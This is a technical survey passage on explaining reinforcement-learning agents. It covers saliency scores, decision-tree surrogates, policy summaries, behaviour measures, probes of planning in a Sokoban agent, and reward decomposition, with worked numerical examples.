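Relevance means that the change should not rearrange the other actions among themselves. SARFA leaves out the chosen action, works out the shares of the rest before and after, and compares them with the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. This gives K, which is 1 if the other actions keep their proportions and falls towards 0 as they change. The final score is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, which is low if either of them is low:

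$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D}, \qquad S = \frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K + \Delta p}$$

The table shows the results of both formulas for the two cases above and two more. The agent takes the first action in every row, and the shares are in brackets.

| Effect of removing the feature | Before | After | Half squared change | Δp | K | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen action loses ground to its only rival | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) | 0.09 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 |
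| The other two actions swap shares | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) | 0.09 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 |
| Only the chosen action's Q-value falls | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.64, 0.16) | 0.08 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Only the third action's Q-value rises | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.16, 0.64) | 0.22 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.39 |

SARFA correctly separates the first two rows. It also reverses the order of the last two, because it gives less weight to a feature whose only effect is to suppress another action.

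That discount is questionable. In the chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 makes a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive. Puri and colleagues consider the pawn irrelevant because it doesn't affect the value of the move to b6. But if a player asks "why b6 rather than b4?", the pawn is a good answer. SARFA in effect treats all the other moves together as the foil, while Miller's review suggests that people usually have a particular one in mind. Of the 54 feature-importance papers that Saulières lists, only five answer "why this action rather than that one?" by producing a similar state in which the agent would have acted differently.

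SARFA's scores also depend on the units of reward. After its three trips, the hospital robot had Q-values of 5 for the short way and 2.25 for the long way, which gives the short way a share of 0.94. If the hospital had set the reward for a delivery at 1 instead of 10, and the penalty for a fall at −1, the Q-values would be 0.5 and 0.225, and the share would be 0.57. The robot would make the same choices, but the importance scores could be quite different.

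### The chess evaluation

To test SARFA, Puri and colleagues took 100 chess puzzles, each with a single correct move. Three experts with ratings above 2200 marked the pieces that mattered for that move, and the researchers used the majority vote. SARFA's scores agreed with the experts better than those of the two earlier methods. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.92, meaning a piece the experts had marked outscored an unmarked one about 92 times in 100. The harmonic mean of Δp and K also did better than either alone or other ways of combining them. When the researchers removed a random unimportant piece from each puzzle, the area under the curve stayed at 0.92.

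These results show that SARFA finds the pieces that strong players consider important. They are weaker evidence that its maps faithfully show what led the program to choose the move. If a program chose the right move for an odd reason, a faithful map would differ from the experts' choices and get a low score. The chess tests used Stockfish 10, which searches ahead using hand-designed rules for evaluating positions and did not learn by reinforcement. The paper also shows example maps for agents that learned by reinforcement.

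Forty players also solved more puzzles with SARFA's maps than without them (72% against 57%), but SARFA had computed them from the solutions, so the maps may have worked as hints.

### What the answer can contain

SARFA and the earlier methods alter one feature at a time, so they can miss features that matter. In the road-sign example, either feature alone identifies the junction, so a method that hid one at a time and averaged over the signs the car actually meets would score both at zero for the first right turn. The Shapley calculation gave each 0.25. Puri and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring such dependencies may produce incorrect maps. They add that SARFA can only remove things, so it can't show that a move depended on a square being empty.

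The agent's choice may also depend on something no longer on the screen. The Atari agents have a memory of earlier frames. When Greydanus and colleagues weakened it by 1%, the policy changed most just before the ball reached the paddle. They call this result preliminary, since any disturbance might have the largest effect at that moment.

Better methods could fix these faults, but they would still show only which inputs the choice depended on at that step. The visitor might learn that the robot's turn depended on the wet floor and not on the parcel's weight. They still wouldn't know whether the robot avoids wet floors at other junctions, or from which trips it learned to avoid this one. Puri and colleagues say that such an explanation gives no direct insight into a model's general behaviour and may not apply in another situation.

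## The case for explaining the whole policy

Some faults don't show in any single action. Rachum and colleagues imagine a music recommender that works well, except that it answers 10% of queries with *The Final Countdown* by the band Europe. Its operators would urgently want to know why. Asking why it played the song on one occasion wouldn't help them, because the song is a reasonable choice for that query. The fault is how often the recommender plays it, and a better saliency map wouldn't explain that.

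A pattern of actions can matter even when one of the actions is obviously bad. Rachum and colleagues also describe warehouse robots that drove towards each other at high speed and swerved at the last moment, until three collided and caused a fire. An explanation of that collision might cite details specific to that day and omit the pattern that made a collision likely sooner or later.

Another reason for the hospital manager to ask about the policy is that ten new robots will meet situations nobody has seen yet. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, argue that people need an overview of an agent's behaviour when they choose between agents or decide how much to let one do unsupervised. Someone who can predict where a self-driving car will struggle can be ready to take over there. Explanations of past actions help with such predictions only if the person can generalise from them correctly.

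To give people this overview, researchers have mostly either rewritten the policy in a readable form or shown selected examples of the agent's behavior.

### Copying a network into a decision tree

A surrogate policy is a simpler, readable model trained to imitate an opaque one. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a well-known method for making surrogate policies. VIPER turns a neural network's policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the features of a state ("is the ball to the left of the paddle?") that ends in an action.

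The obvious way to make such a copy is to record what the network does in many states and train a tree to do the same. But a mistake by the tree can lead it into states the network never visited, where it has no examples to follow. An older algorithm called DAGGER deals with this by letting the tree act and recording what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches.

DAGGER still treats every mistake as equally serious, so it can favor the worse of two copies of a policy. Bastani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy is to walk left along a row of positions and turn off at one of them to collect a large reward. A copy that always walks left agrees with the best policy everywhere except at the turn, but it earns nothing. A better copy always walks right and reaches a reward nearly as large at the other end, even though it disagrees with the best policy almost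 everywhere.

VIPER therefore gives each state a weight according to how much a wrong action could cost there:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

A state's weight is V(s), the value estimate if the network makes its own choice, minus the Q-value of the worst action. Suppose a state has two actions with Q-values of 5 and 4.9, and the network takes the better one. The weight is 5 − 4.9 = 0.1, so it hardly matters whether the tree copies the network here. If the Q-values are 5 and −5, the weight is 10, and the state is a hundred times as likely to enter the tree's training set as the first one.

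The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The current policy plays several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. The algorithm labels each state in those episodes with the action the network would take, and adds it to a growing collection.
3. It draws a training set from the collection, choosing states in proportion to their weights.
4. It fits a new tree to that set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.
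5. After a fixed number of rounds (80 for the Atari game Pong), it keeps the best tree.

The weight is an upper limit on the expected return a mistake would lose, and it can be much larger than the actual loss. If three actions have Q-values of 5, 4.9 and −5, the weight is 10 even if the tree's only likely mistake is to take the second action, which would lose 0.1. For networks that don't produce Q-values, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability instead, so the weight reflects how unlikely the network is to choose an action and only indirectly how much return the action would lose.

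| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Toy Pong (keep a ball in play against a wall) | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah (make a simulated robot run) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The scores in the first three rows are the highest possible. For cart-pole, a single yes-or-no test is enough. The weighting seems to account for much of the method's success, since DAGGER needed 7,967 nodes to reach a perfect score on Atari Pong, about ten times as many as VIPER.

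### Proofs about the copy

Bastani and colleagues wanted decision trees mainly because people can prove things about them. A tree divides the possible states into regions and takes one action in each. In toy Pong, the ball and paddle move in straight lines between bounces, so the whole game reduces to a set of linear inequalities. They used a solver to search for a case where the ball starts in the upper half of the screen and doesn't return there within 40 steps. If none exists, the ball always comes back, so the tree never loses.

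The solver found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it. The tree had a perfect average score over 50 test games, so those games had not revealed the fault. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One added a test at the top of the tree to force a safer action in those states, and the other lengthened the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses.

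This proof strongly supports looking at whole policies, because explaining individual actions, however many, could not have ruled out every losing game. The other proofs are narrower. For cart-pole, the researchers used a linear approximation of the physics to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. For Atari Pong, they had no model of the game, so they measured how far a state would have to change before the tree chose a different action.

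But the proofs apply only to the tree. The original network did not have the losing case in toy Pong, and Bastani and colleagues say they cannot tell whether it has other losing cases of its own. A hospital that replaced its network with the tree would get both the guarantee and a faithful explanation, since the tree would be making the decisions. If the hospital kept the network and used the tree only to explain it, the tree would be a hypothesis about the network, and it could be wrong even if the two had agreed on every trip so far.

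For example, a tree that tests only the arrow would perfectly copy the driverless car that reads road signs on every real trip, even if the car's network depended entirely on the distance. Similarly, the Atari Pong tree can't show which parts of the screen the network responded to, because the tree tests numbers such as the ball's position and speed, while the network saw images.

A readable surrogate can misrepresent the policy it approximates. One way to avoid this is to learn a readable policy from the start. Of the 88 papers on readable policies that Saulières lists, 54 do this and the other 34 build surrogates.

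In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) extract logical rules from an agent's choices and calculate an activation rate for each action, which shows how well the rules match what the agent does. They also measure the distance between two sets of rules, which can show that two policies with the same return work quite differently. But the rules can only use concepts that people defined in advance, so if a network relies on something nobody thought of, it will show up only as a low activation rate.

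### Trees that nobody can read

A decision tree with 769 nodes contains 384 tests and 385 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't work through trees like this themselves. The paper accepts that one can always look up the rules that led to an action, but argues that this doesn't make a deep tree interpretable.

The objection damages the policy explanation more than the action explanation. Bastani and colleagues limited the depth of their Pong trees to 16, so a reader can find the reason for any one move by reading at most 16 tests. To understand the policy, a reader would have to keep hundreds of tests in mind and see how they fit together. A large tree may therefore be quite a good way to explain one turn to the visitor but a poor way to explain the whole policy to the manager.

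Readers can get a smaller tree by accepting worse play. On Atari Pong, VIPER needed 127 nodes to score 20 and 769 to score 21, about six times as many for one more point. Some of the size may also be avoidable. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees, though much smaller than DAGGER's, still don't offer the best trade-off between size and performance.

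In *Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models*, Deproost, Steckelmacher and Nowé (2026) point out that a policy may be simple in most states and complicated in a few, so their method tries to add complexity only where the policy needs it. To copy the policy, the method first fits one linear formula to all of the agent's recorded choices. It then uses the agent's critic to look for states where the formula's action has a low value estimate, groups those states into clusters, and gives each cluster its own formula. To find out what the copy does in a state, a reader looks up the nearest cluster centre and applies its formula. The researchers report that a reasonably small set of formulas comes close to the original policy's performance.

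They criticise earlier methods for copying actions without regard to their value, which is fair for many methods but not for VIPER. Their own use of the critic also has a weakness that VIPER's weight avoids. They look for states where the copy's action has a low value, rather than states where it has a lower value than the original's action. Suppose the best available action in one state is worth −5 and the copy takes it, while in another state the copy takes an action worth 4 and the original would have taken one worth 10. The method would add a formula for the first state before the second, although the copy already takes the best action in the first.

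In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) use small trees at three levels of detail instead of a single tree. The trees explain a shield, a separate program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. A shield may permit several actions in the same state, and a single tree that lists all the permitted combinations becomes too large to read.

In their example, a vehicle is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and the operator asks why the vehicle may not keep its speed. The top tree shows that the situation is critical, meaning that some actions are too risky, because the distance is between 3 and 10 metres. The next tree shows that only braking is safe because the distance is under 5 metres. The last tree shows that at its present speed the vehicle would move to position 5 and, even if it braked then, would hit the obstacle within two more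 steps. Rieder and colleagues report that their trees are several orders of magnitude smaller than the original shield. This is partly because the trees explain less, since the neural network still chooses among the permitted actions and nothing explains how.

### Choosing scenes for people to watch

A policy summary avoids the problem of size by leaving most of the policy out. Watching an agent at random is slow and often uninformative, because a self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam. HIGHLIGHTS, the method that Amir and Amir developed, picks out short clips of situations where the agent's choice makes a large difference. It measures the importance of a state by the gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value:

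$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The algorithm runs the agent in simulation, calculates the importance of each state as it comes up, and keeps the most important ones. In the original experiments, it ran 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept five clips. Each clip had 40 states, including ten after the important one, so viewers could see what led up to the choice and what followed. A new clip could not begin too soon after the previous one.

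The most important states are often alike, so a summary can fill up with clips of nearly the same escape from a ghost. The HIGHLIGHTS-DIV variant therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces it only if the new state is more important. This lets a less important scene stay if it shows something different. In Amir and Amir's user studies, people who saw either kind of summary were better at picking the stronger player than people who saw random clips.

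For an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this measure of importance is the same as VIPER's weight, because V(s) is then the highest Q-value and both formulas give the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values. So the states that VIPER weights most heavily when copying the policy are the ones that HIGHLIGHTS would show to a viewer, and both methods depend on the agent's value estimates to find them.

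Those estimates can be badly wrong, as they were for the hospital robot. After its second trip, its Q-values at the junction were 2.25 for the long way and 0 for the short way, so the junction's importance was 2.25. In the hallway, it had always kept left, which had a Q-value of 7.5, while keeping right still had its starting value of 0, so the hallway's importance was 7.5. The choice at the junction actually changes the expected return by 3, and the choice in the hallway doesn't change it. A summary with room for one scene would show the manager the robot keeping left in the hallway, and VIPER would give more weight to copying that choice than to copying the turn at the junction.

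Amir and Amir acknowledge that poorly trained agents may fail to identify the states that people would consider important, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents. They also say that the measure may not make sense when there are many possible actions, because the worst one may be something the agent would never do. A car on an empty motorway could always swerve into the barrier, so the gap would be large in almost every state.

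Clips of dramatic moments also give a poor idea of how often things happen. If the music recommender handled one query per step, five clips of 40 steps would contain about 20 plays of *The Final Countdown*, and a viewer would probably notice. A habit that appeared once in a thousand queries, and never in a state with a large gap, would most likely not appear in the clips. Amir and Amir say that summaries should also convey how likely the agent is to meet each state.

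A surrogate can leave out the song entirely. Suppose that for every query the recommender plays a well-matched song with probability 90% and *The Final Countdown* with probability 10%. A VIPER tree takes one fixed action in each state, so an accurate tree would always play the well-matched song. It would agree with the recommender on nine queries in ten but never reproduce the fault that the operators wanted explained.

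### A behaviour as a number

Rachum and colleagues conclude that the policy is too broad a target for questions like the operators' and that a single action is too narrow. The recommender does a great deal that is of no interest here, and an account of all of it would bury the one thing they want to know. They propose recurring behaviour as a target in between. Drawing on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who analysed a habit such as smoking as a tendency to do certain things in certain conditions, they give behaviour four properties:

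- It consists of actions that the agent tends to take.
- It recurs over many episodes.
- It comes in degrees, so a policy can show it strongly or weakly.
- It has a limited scope, such as particular states or particular kinds of action.

They then define a measure of behaviour as any function from a policy to a number:

$$m : \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Here Π is the set of all possible policies, and a higher number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For the recommender, m could be the average probability that it recommends *The Final Countdown* over a fixed set of queries, which would be 0.1. We can then replace the vague question "why does it keep doing this?" with "why is m as high as 0.1?"

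One of their examples is tailgating. The measure takes a fixed set of situations in which the car is close behind another and averages the probability that it does anything other than slow down:

$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\bigl[1 - \pi(\text{slower} \mid o)\bigr]$$

Suppose there are three such situations, and the car slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The measure is then (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7)/3 = 0.4. If a change in training raised all three probabilities to 0.9, the measure would fall to 0.1. Calculating the measure takes three runs of the network and no simulated driving. Because it depends smoothly on the network's parameters, researchers can calculate which parameter changes would raise or lower it.

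It is hard to capture a behaviour exactly in a formula. A driver who moves to another lane is not tailgating but would still raise the score. Overtaking is even harder to capture. Rachum and colleagues point out that if a measure checks whether the car pulls out 20 metres behind another vehicle, a car that always pulls out at 10 metres may score close to zero. Overtaking also takes several actions in sequence. In addition, a given policy may never meet some of the situations in the fixed set, and its choices in them could be meaningless.

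The definition is also looser than the four properties. Expected return fits it because it is a function from a policy to a number, and so does the difference between the probabilities of two actions in a single state. Rachum and colleagues welcome the second case because it covers contrastive questions such as "why overtake rather than stay in lane?" The visitor's question about one turn therefore fits too, although one turn is not a recurring behaviour.

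What they offer is a way to specify a question, and they have not implemented a method that answers it. They do explain how three existing methods could be adapted, including the Shapley calculation described earlier. Another of the three, COUNTERPOL, looks for the smallest change to a policy that would bring its return to a chosen level. With a behaviour in place of the return, it would minimise

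$$\lvert m(\pi) - m^* \rvert + k \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$$

where π₀ is the original policy, m* is the target level, and the second term is a penalty for moving away from the original. An engineer could ask what would have to change for a measure of dangerous driving to fall from 0.7 to 0.1. The answer might be that the car should slow down more often when another vehicle is close ahead and otherwise drive as before. There may be several equally small changes that would work, and the method would return only one of them.

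For future tests, Rachum and colleagues built a driving simulator and defined a collision measure from six scenes in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later. In their example run, the agent first learned to avoid crashes by driving slowly in the right-hand lane, but after about 4 million steps it began to drive faster and crash more. They attribute this to the reward, because the gain from extra speed outweighed the penalty for a few more crashes. This explanation of a recurring behaviour is plausible, but they reached it by reading the reward function and the training curves.

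### Purposes and plans

Summaries and behaviour measures describe what an agent does but not why. A viewer who sees Ms. Pac-Man wait beside a power pellet has to guess whether the agent is luring the ghosts closer or is stuck.

In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) try to explain the purpose of an agent's behaviour. A policy graph is a map of that behaviour, which researchers build by watching the agent. Each point stands for a group of similar states, which a person has described in simple terms, and each link shows how often the agent takes an action there and where it leads. The user then proposes possible goals, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent seems to be pursuing each one at any moment. This makes it possible to answer questions such as "why would you take this action at this state?" by showing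 whether the action helps or hinders a goal.

The method needs no access to the agent's network or rewards, which is useful for an outside auditor. For the same reason, it can't establish that the agent represents any goal. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to an opaque agent is risky and may not be strictly correct, but defend it as practical because people do it all the time.

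In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside the network instead. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The agent is model-free, meaning it was not given a separate model of the game for trying out moves in advance. But it has a memory, and its network runs three rounds of computation before each move.

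If the agent plans, its memory should contain information about moves it has not yet made. Bush and colleagues defined two such facts for every square on the board: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off it, if either ever happens. They then trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers, to predict these facts from the part of the memory that corresponds to the square.

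The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board, and each had only 160 parameters, so the information was probably already in the agent's memory rather than computed by the probe. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The predictions became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation.

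Information in a network's memory may not affect what the agent does, so Bush and colleagues also changed the memory. They designed levels with a short and a long route and added the probe's pattern for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the pattern for the direction they wanted. They counted an intervention as a success if the agent then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size.

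| What the researchers redirected | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The agent's own route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The agent's own route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| The route of a box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| The route of a box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| The route of a box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

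These are good results, particularly for the route of a box in the third layer, where random patterns almost never worked. For the agent's own route, the success of random patterns varied widely, with standard deviations of more than 30 percentage points, so some of them must have worked fairly often. The averages are still far apart, and the interventions are much stronger evidence than the arrows alone. In the researchers' examples, the arrows also moved to the long route after an intervention, which suggests that the agent was following a new plan and not just failing to follow the old one.

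The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker. Bush and colleagues show cases in which the arrows first trace an obvious but impossible route and then change to a longer one that works. They describe this evidence as qualitative. The arrows show which route the agent has settled on, but not why it preferred that route.

A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), examines how a network of the same type builds its plans. It identifies parts of the network's memory, called path channels, that directly represent the tendency to move in a given direction in the near or distant future. It then analyses the network's small filters to work out how the plan develops.

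If an agent forms a plan of this kind, a good explanation of its behaviour should include the plan. When the agent steps away from a box, a saliency map might highlight the box and a nearby wall, but the plan could show that the agent is walking round to push the box from the other side, towards a particular target. A surrogate tree could copy every move without containing a plan, so a reader would learn nothing from it about the search that produced the moves.

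Nobody knows how common such plans are. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a different type of network playing Sokoban, and in a similar agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. Sokoban suits their method unusually well, because each square of the board has its own place in the network's memory and the researchers could guess in advance what a plan would consist of. They say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

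## The case for explaining value estimates and credit

The Sokoban agent's plan doesn't show why it preferred one route to another. The agent's value estimates are an obvious place to look for the reason. Training pushes an agent only towards a higher return, so the return it expects from an action is a natural reason for taking it.

A saliency map might show the visitor that the hospital robot's turn depended on the wet floor, but not what was wrong with a wet floor. A value estimate can fill that gap, because it links the floor to a likely fall and the fall to a penalty of 10. Value estimates also suit contrastive questions. A Q-learning robot has an estimate for each action, so the answer to "why the long way rather than the short way?" can start from two numbers that the robot really did compare. (In an actor-critic robot the estimates only guided the training, so the same answer is on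 weaker ground.)

Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, point out that few researchers have tried to explain these estimates directly. One difficulty is that a Q-value is a single number, so it doesn't show which rewards went into it. Some researchers therefore split the estimate up to show which future rewards contribute to an action's estimated value. Others ask which earlier actions or training experiences deserve credit for a result.

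### One estimate for each kind of reward

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (2019), Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues give the agent a separate Q-value for each type of reward. The agent still takes the action with the highest total. To explain why it preferred action a₁ to action a₂, they subtract one set of Q-values from the other, type by type:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a), \qquad \Delta_c = Q_c(s,a_1) - Q_c(s,a_2)$$

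Suppose an agent is landing a rocket and can either fire its engine or drift.

| Reward type | Fire the engine | Drift | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| Fuel | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Crashing | −3 | −5 | +2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | +2 |

The agent fires the engine, since 5 is more than 3. Three differences are easy to read, but some games have more than ten types of reward. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore define a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages:

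$$\text{the smallest set } M \text{ such that } \sum_{c \in M} \Delta_c > \sum_{c:\,\Delta_c < 0} |\Delta_c|$$

Here the only disadvantage is the fuel loss of 1. The crash difference of +2 by itself outweighs that loss, whereas the goal difference of +1 only equals it. The explanation is therefore that the agent fired the engine because it expected a smaller crash penalty, which was worth the extra fuel. The method also lists the disadvantages that make each chosen advantage necessary, in this case just the fuel.

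Splitting an estimate can also expose a mistake that the total hides. After its three trips, the hospital robot preferred the short way, which it estimated at 5 against 2.25 for the alternative. The next table splits those estimates, and the true expected returns, into rewards for deliveries and penalties for falls.

| Route | Deliveries | Falls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, robot's estimate | 5 | 0 | 5 |
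| Long way, robot's estimate | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| Short way, true expected return | 8 | −2 | 6 |
| Long way, true expected return | 9 | 0 | 9 |

An engineer who saw only the totals of 5 and 2.25 would have little reason to object. But a zero for falls on a wet floor is plainly wrong, and an engineer who saw it could guess the cause, which is that the robot has never fallen.

Juozapaitis and colleagues found faults of this sort in Lunar Lander, a game with a bonus of 100 for a safe landing and a penalty of 100 for a crash. Its designers added smaller "shaping" rewards to guide learning, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. At most points in the game, the minimal explanations consisted of the shaping rewards for speed and distance, even close to the pad, where the researchers expected the crash penalty to govern the agent's choices. One version of the agent also gave large positive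 estimates for types of reward that can only be negative. The researchers traced these to Adam, a widely used training algorithm, which can push such estimates slightly above zero early in training. The agent's own updates then amplify the error.

Nobody could have found these faults by reading the reward function, because it gives the size of each reward but not how much of it the agent expects. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Ms. Pac-Man, where an ordinary pill is worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost between 20 and 160. An agent trained on these rewards concentrates on ordinary pills rather than ghosts because there are so many pills. In the paper's user studies, bar charts of the separate Q-values helped people work out such agents' priorities.

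### Parts that belong to different futures

The separate Q-values are only useful if they all describe the same future. An earlier method, HRA (Hybrid Reward Architecture), trains each of them as if its own type of reward were the only one that mattered. Juozapaitis and colleagues train them together instead. The two methods correct the estimate for type c towards different targets:

$$\text{HRA: } r_c + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_c(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{joint: } r_c + \gamma\, Q_c(s',a^+), \quad a^+ = \arg\max_{a'} \sum_c Q_c(s',a')$$

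In the joint method, a⁺ is the action the agent would take next. Suppose that the next state offers gold worth 10 or a treasure chest worth 15, and that taking either one ends the game. HRA computes its gold estimate as if the agent will take the gold, and its treasure estimate as if the agent will take the chest. Without discounting, these add up to 25, but the agent can earn at most 15. The joint method computes both estimates as if the agent will take the chest, so they are 0 for gold and 15 for treasure.

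This error made an HRA agent fail in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold and treasure. The agent reached the square directly below the treasure and then walked into a wall until the episode ended. Its separate Q-values showed that it did this because it expected some extra gold from every action except the one that took the treasure. Its gold estimate assumed a later trip among the cliffs, which the agent never made.

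Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the joint method converges to the correct value for each type when the estimates are stored in a table. They have no such proof for neural networks. But Cliffworld is small enough to calculate the true values, and there the joint method's neural network estimates came to match them almost exactly, while HRA's did not.

Septon and colleagues nevertheless used HRA. They checked in a driving game that their agents learned about as well as agents without separate Q-values, but a good score doesn't show that the bars were accurate. The bars were faithful in that the agents chose actions by adding up the values shown. Those values may still have included rewards that the agents would never collect.

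### Who chooses the reward types

A person has to name the reward types before training, and the explanation depends on that choice. Suppose the rocket's designers had split the crash penalty into one for hard landings and one for tipping over, with a difference of +1 for each. The agent would behave the same way, but no single advantage would outweigh the fuel loss. The minimal explanation would need two of the three advantages, and one of the two could be reaching the goal.

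An explanation can't show a reward type that nobody has named. Septon and colleagues' driving game had types for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-hand lane, but the penalty of 3 for crashing had no type of its own. A crash ends the episode, so a swerve to avoid one would probably show up as a larger expected reward for driving fast or keeping right. A viewer could easily conclude that the car swerved to collect those rewards.

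Many tasks have only one type of reward, so there is nothing to split. If a chess program gets 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, saying that it chose a move with a higher estimated chance of winning explains little. Designers could add types for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, but if those types carried rewards, they would change the agent's objective.

### When the rewards arrive

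Towers and colleagues split the estimate by time, which avoids having to name types of reward. Rewards of (4, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 4) over three steps have the same undiscounted total, although the second arrives two steps later. With a discount factor of 0.9, the totals are 4 and 3.24, and a person who sees only those two numbers can't tell whether the second reward is late or just smaller.

In temporal reward decomposition, the agent predicts each of its next N rewards separately, and adds one last entry for everything after them:

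$$\bigl(\,\mathbb{E}[r_t],\; \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[r_{t+1}],\; \dots,\; \gamma^{N-1}\mathbb{E}[r_{t+N-1}],\; \mathbb{E}\textstyle\sum_{i \ge N} \gamma^i r_{t+i}\bigr)$$

The entries add up to the ordinary Q-value, so the agent can choose its actions as before. For the coin-tossing hospital robot at the junction, the correct entries would be (6, 0) for the short way and (0, 9) for the long way. With these entries, one could explain that the robot gave up an earlier reward for a larger one.

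To train such an agent, the researchers compare its prediction with a target made in three steps:

1. The first entry of the target is the reward that the agent has just received.
2. The entries after it are the agent's predictions from the next state, discounted once and moved along by one place, because the next state's first reward is this state's second.
3. The last two entries merge, since the list would otherwise grow by one each time.

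Each entry has to match its own target. When Towers and colleagues tried correcting only the total, the entries didn't converge to the right values, which is unsurprising because many different lists have the same sum.

They tested the method by retraining existing DQN agents on three Atari games. Each original agent served as a teacher, and the new one learned first from the teacher's recorded play and then from 4 million steps of its own. With 25 separate entries, the new agents scored 399 against the teacher's 387 in Breakout, 1,444 against 1,324 in Space Invaders and 2,756 against 2,433 in Ms. Pac-Man. These gains may come only from the extra training, but the method didn't make the agents much worse. It slowed training by about 10%, from 274 steps per second to 248, partly because the teacher also had to run.

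Since DQN agents count every Atari reward as at most 1, a predicted reward can be read as a probability. In one Space Invaders scene, the agent predicted its next two rewards after 6 and 15 steps, each with high confidence. It spread later rewards over several steps, which is consistent with less certainty about their timing. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the researchers compared firing with doing nothing. The agent predicted a reward sooner if it fired and a similar one slightly later if it waited, and its predictions after that were the same. So the choice probably affected only when the agent hit its target, which two nearly equal Q-values would not have shown.

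The method can also be combined with saliency maps. In Breakout, a map for the reward one step ahead highlighted the ball, while a map for the reward 40 steps ahead gave more weight to the remaining bricks.

These examples fit what a player would expect, but that is fairly weak evidence. Towers and colleagues checked that the entries add up to nearly the same Q-values as the teacher's, but this doesn't show whether each reward is in the right place. The explanations also describe the retrained agent, because nobody can recover the separate entries from a Q-value alone. An operator who kept using the original agent would be reading the predictions of a close copy.

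### Passing a late reward back

All of this concerns rewards that an agent expects, but once an episode is over, a person may want to know what earned the reward. In the Atari game Bowling, the player gets a reward only at the end of a turn, which lasts more than 200 frames. *RUDDER* (2018) introduced a method that moves such rewards back to earlier actions. A neural network with a memory processes the episode and forecasts its total return at each step. The method then credits each step with the change it makes to the forecast. In Bowling, the method moved much of the reward back to the actions that steered the ball towards the pins. In Venture, where the player has to collect treasure, it moved some of the reward to the moment when the player entered a room containing treasure.

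For example, suppose the hospital robot tosses a coin at each choice, there is no discounting, and the forecasts are correct. The forecast at the junction is then 8, the average of 10 for the long way and 6 for the short way.

| Trip | Starting forecast | Credit for the turn | Credit for the next event | Final return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long way, keeps left, delivers | 8 | +2 | 0 (keeping left) | 10 |
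| Short way, stays upright, delivers | 8 | −2 | +4 (staying upright) | 10 |
| Short way, falls | 8 | −2 | −16 (falling) | −10 |

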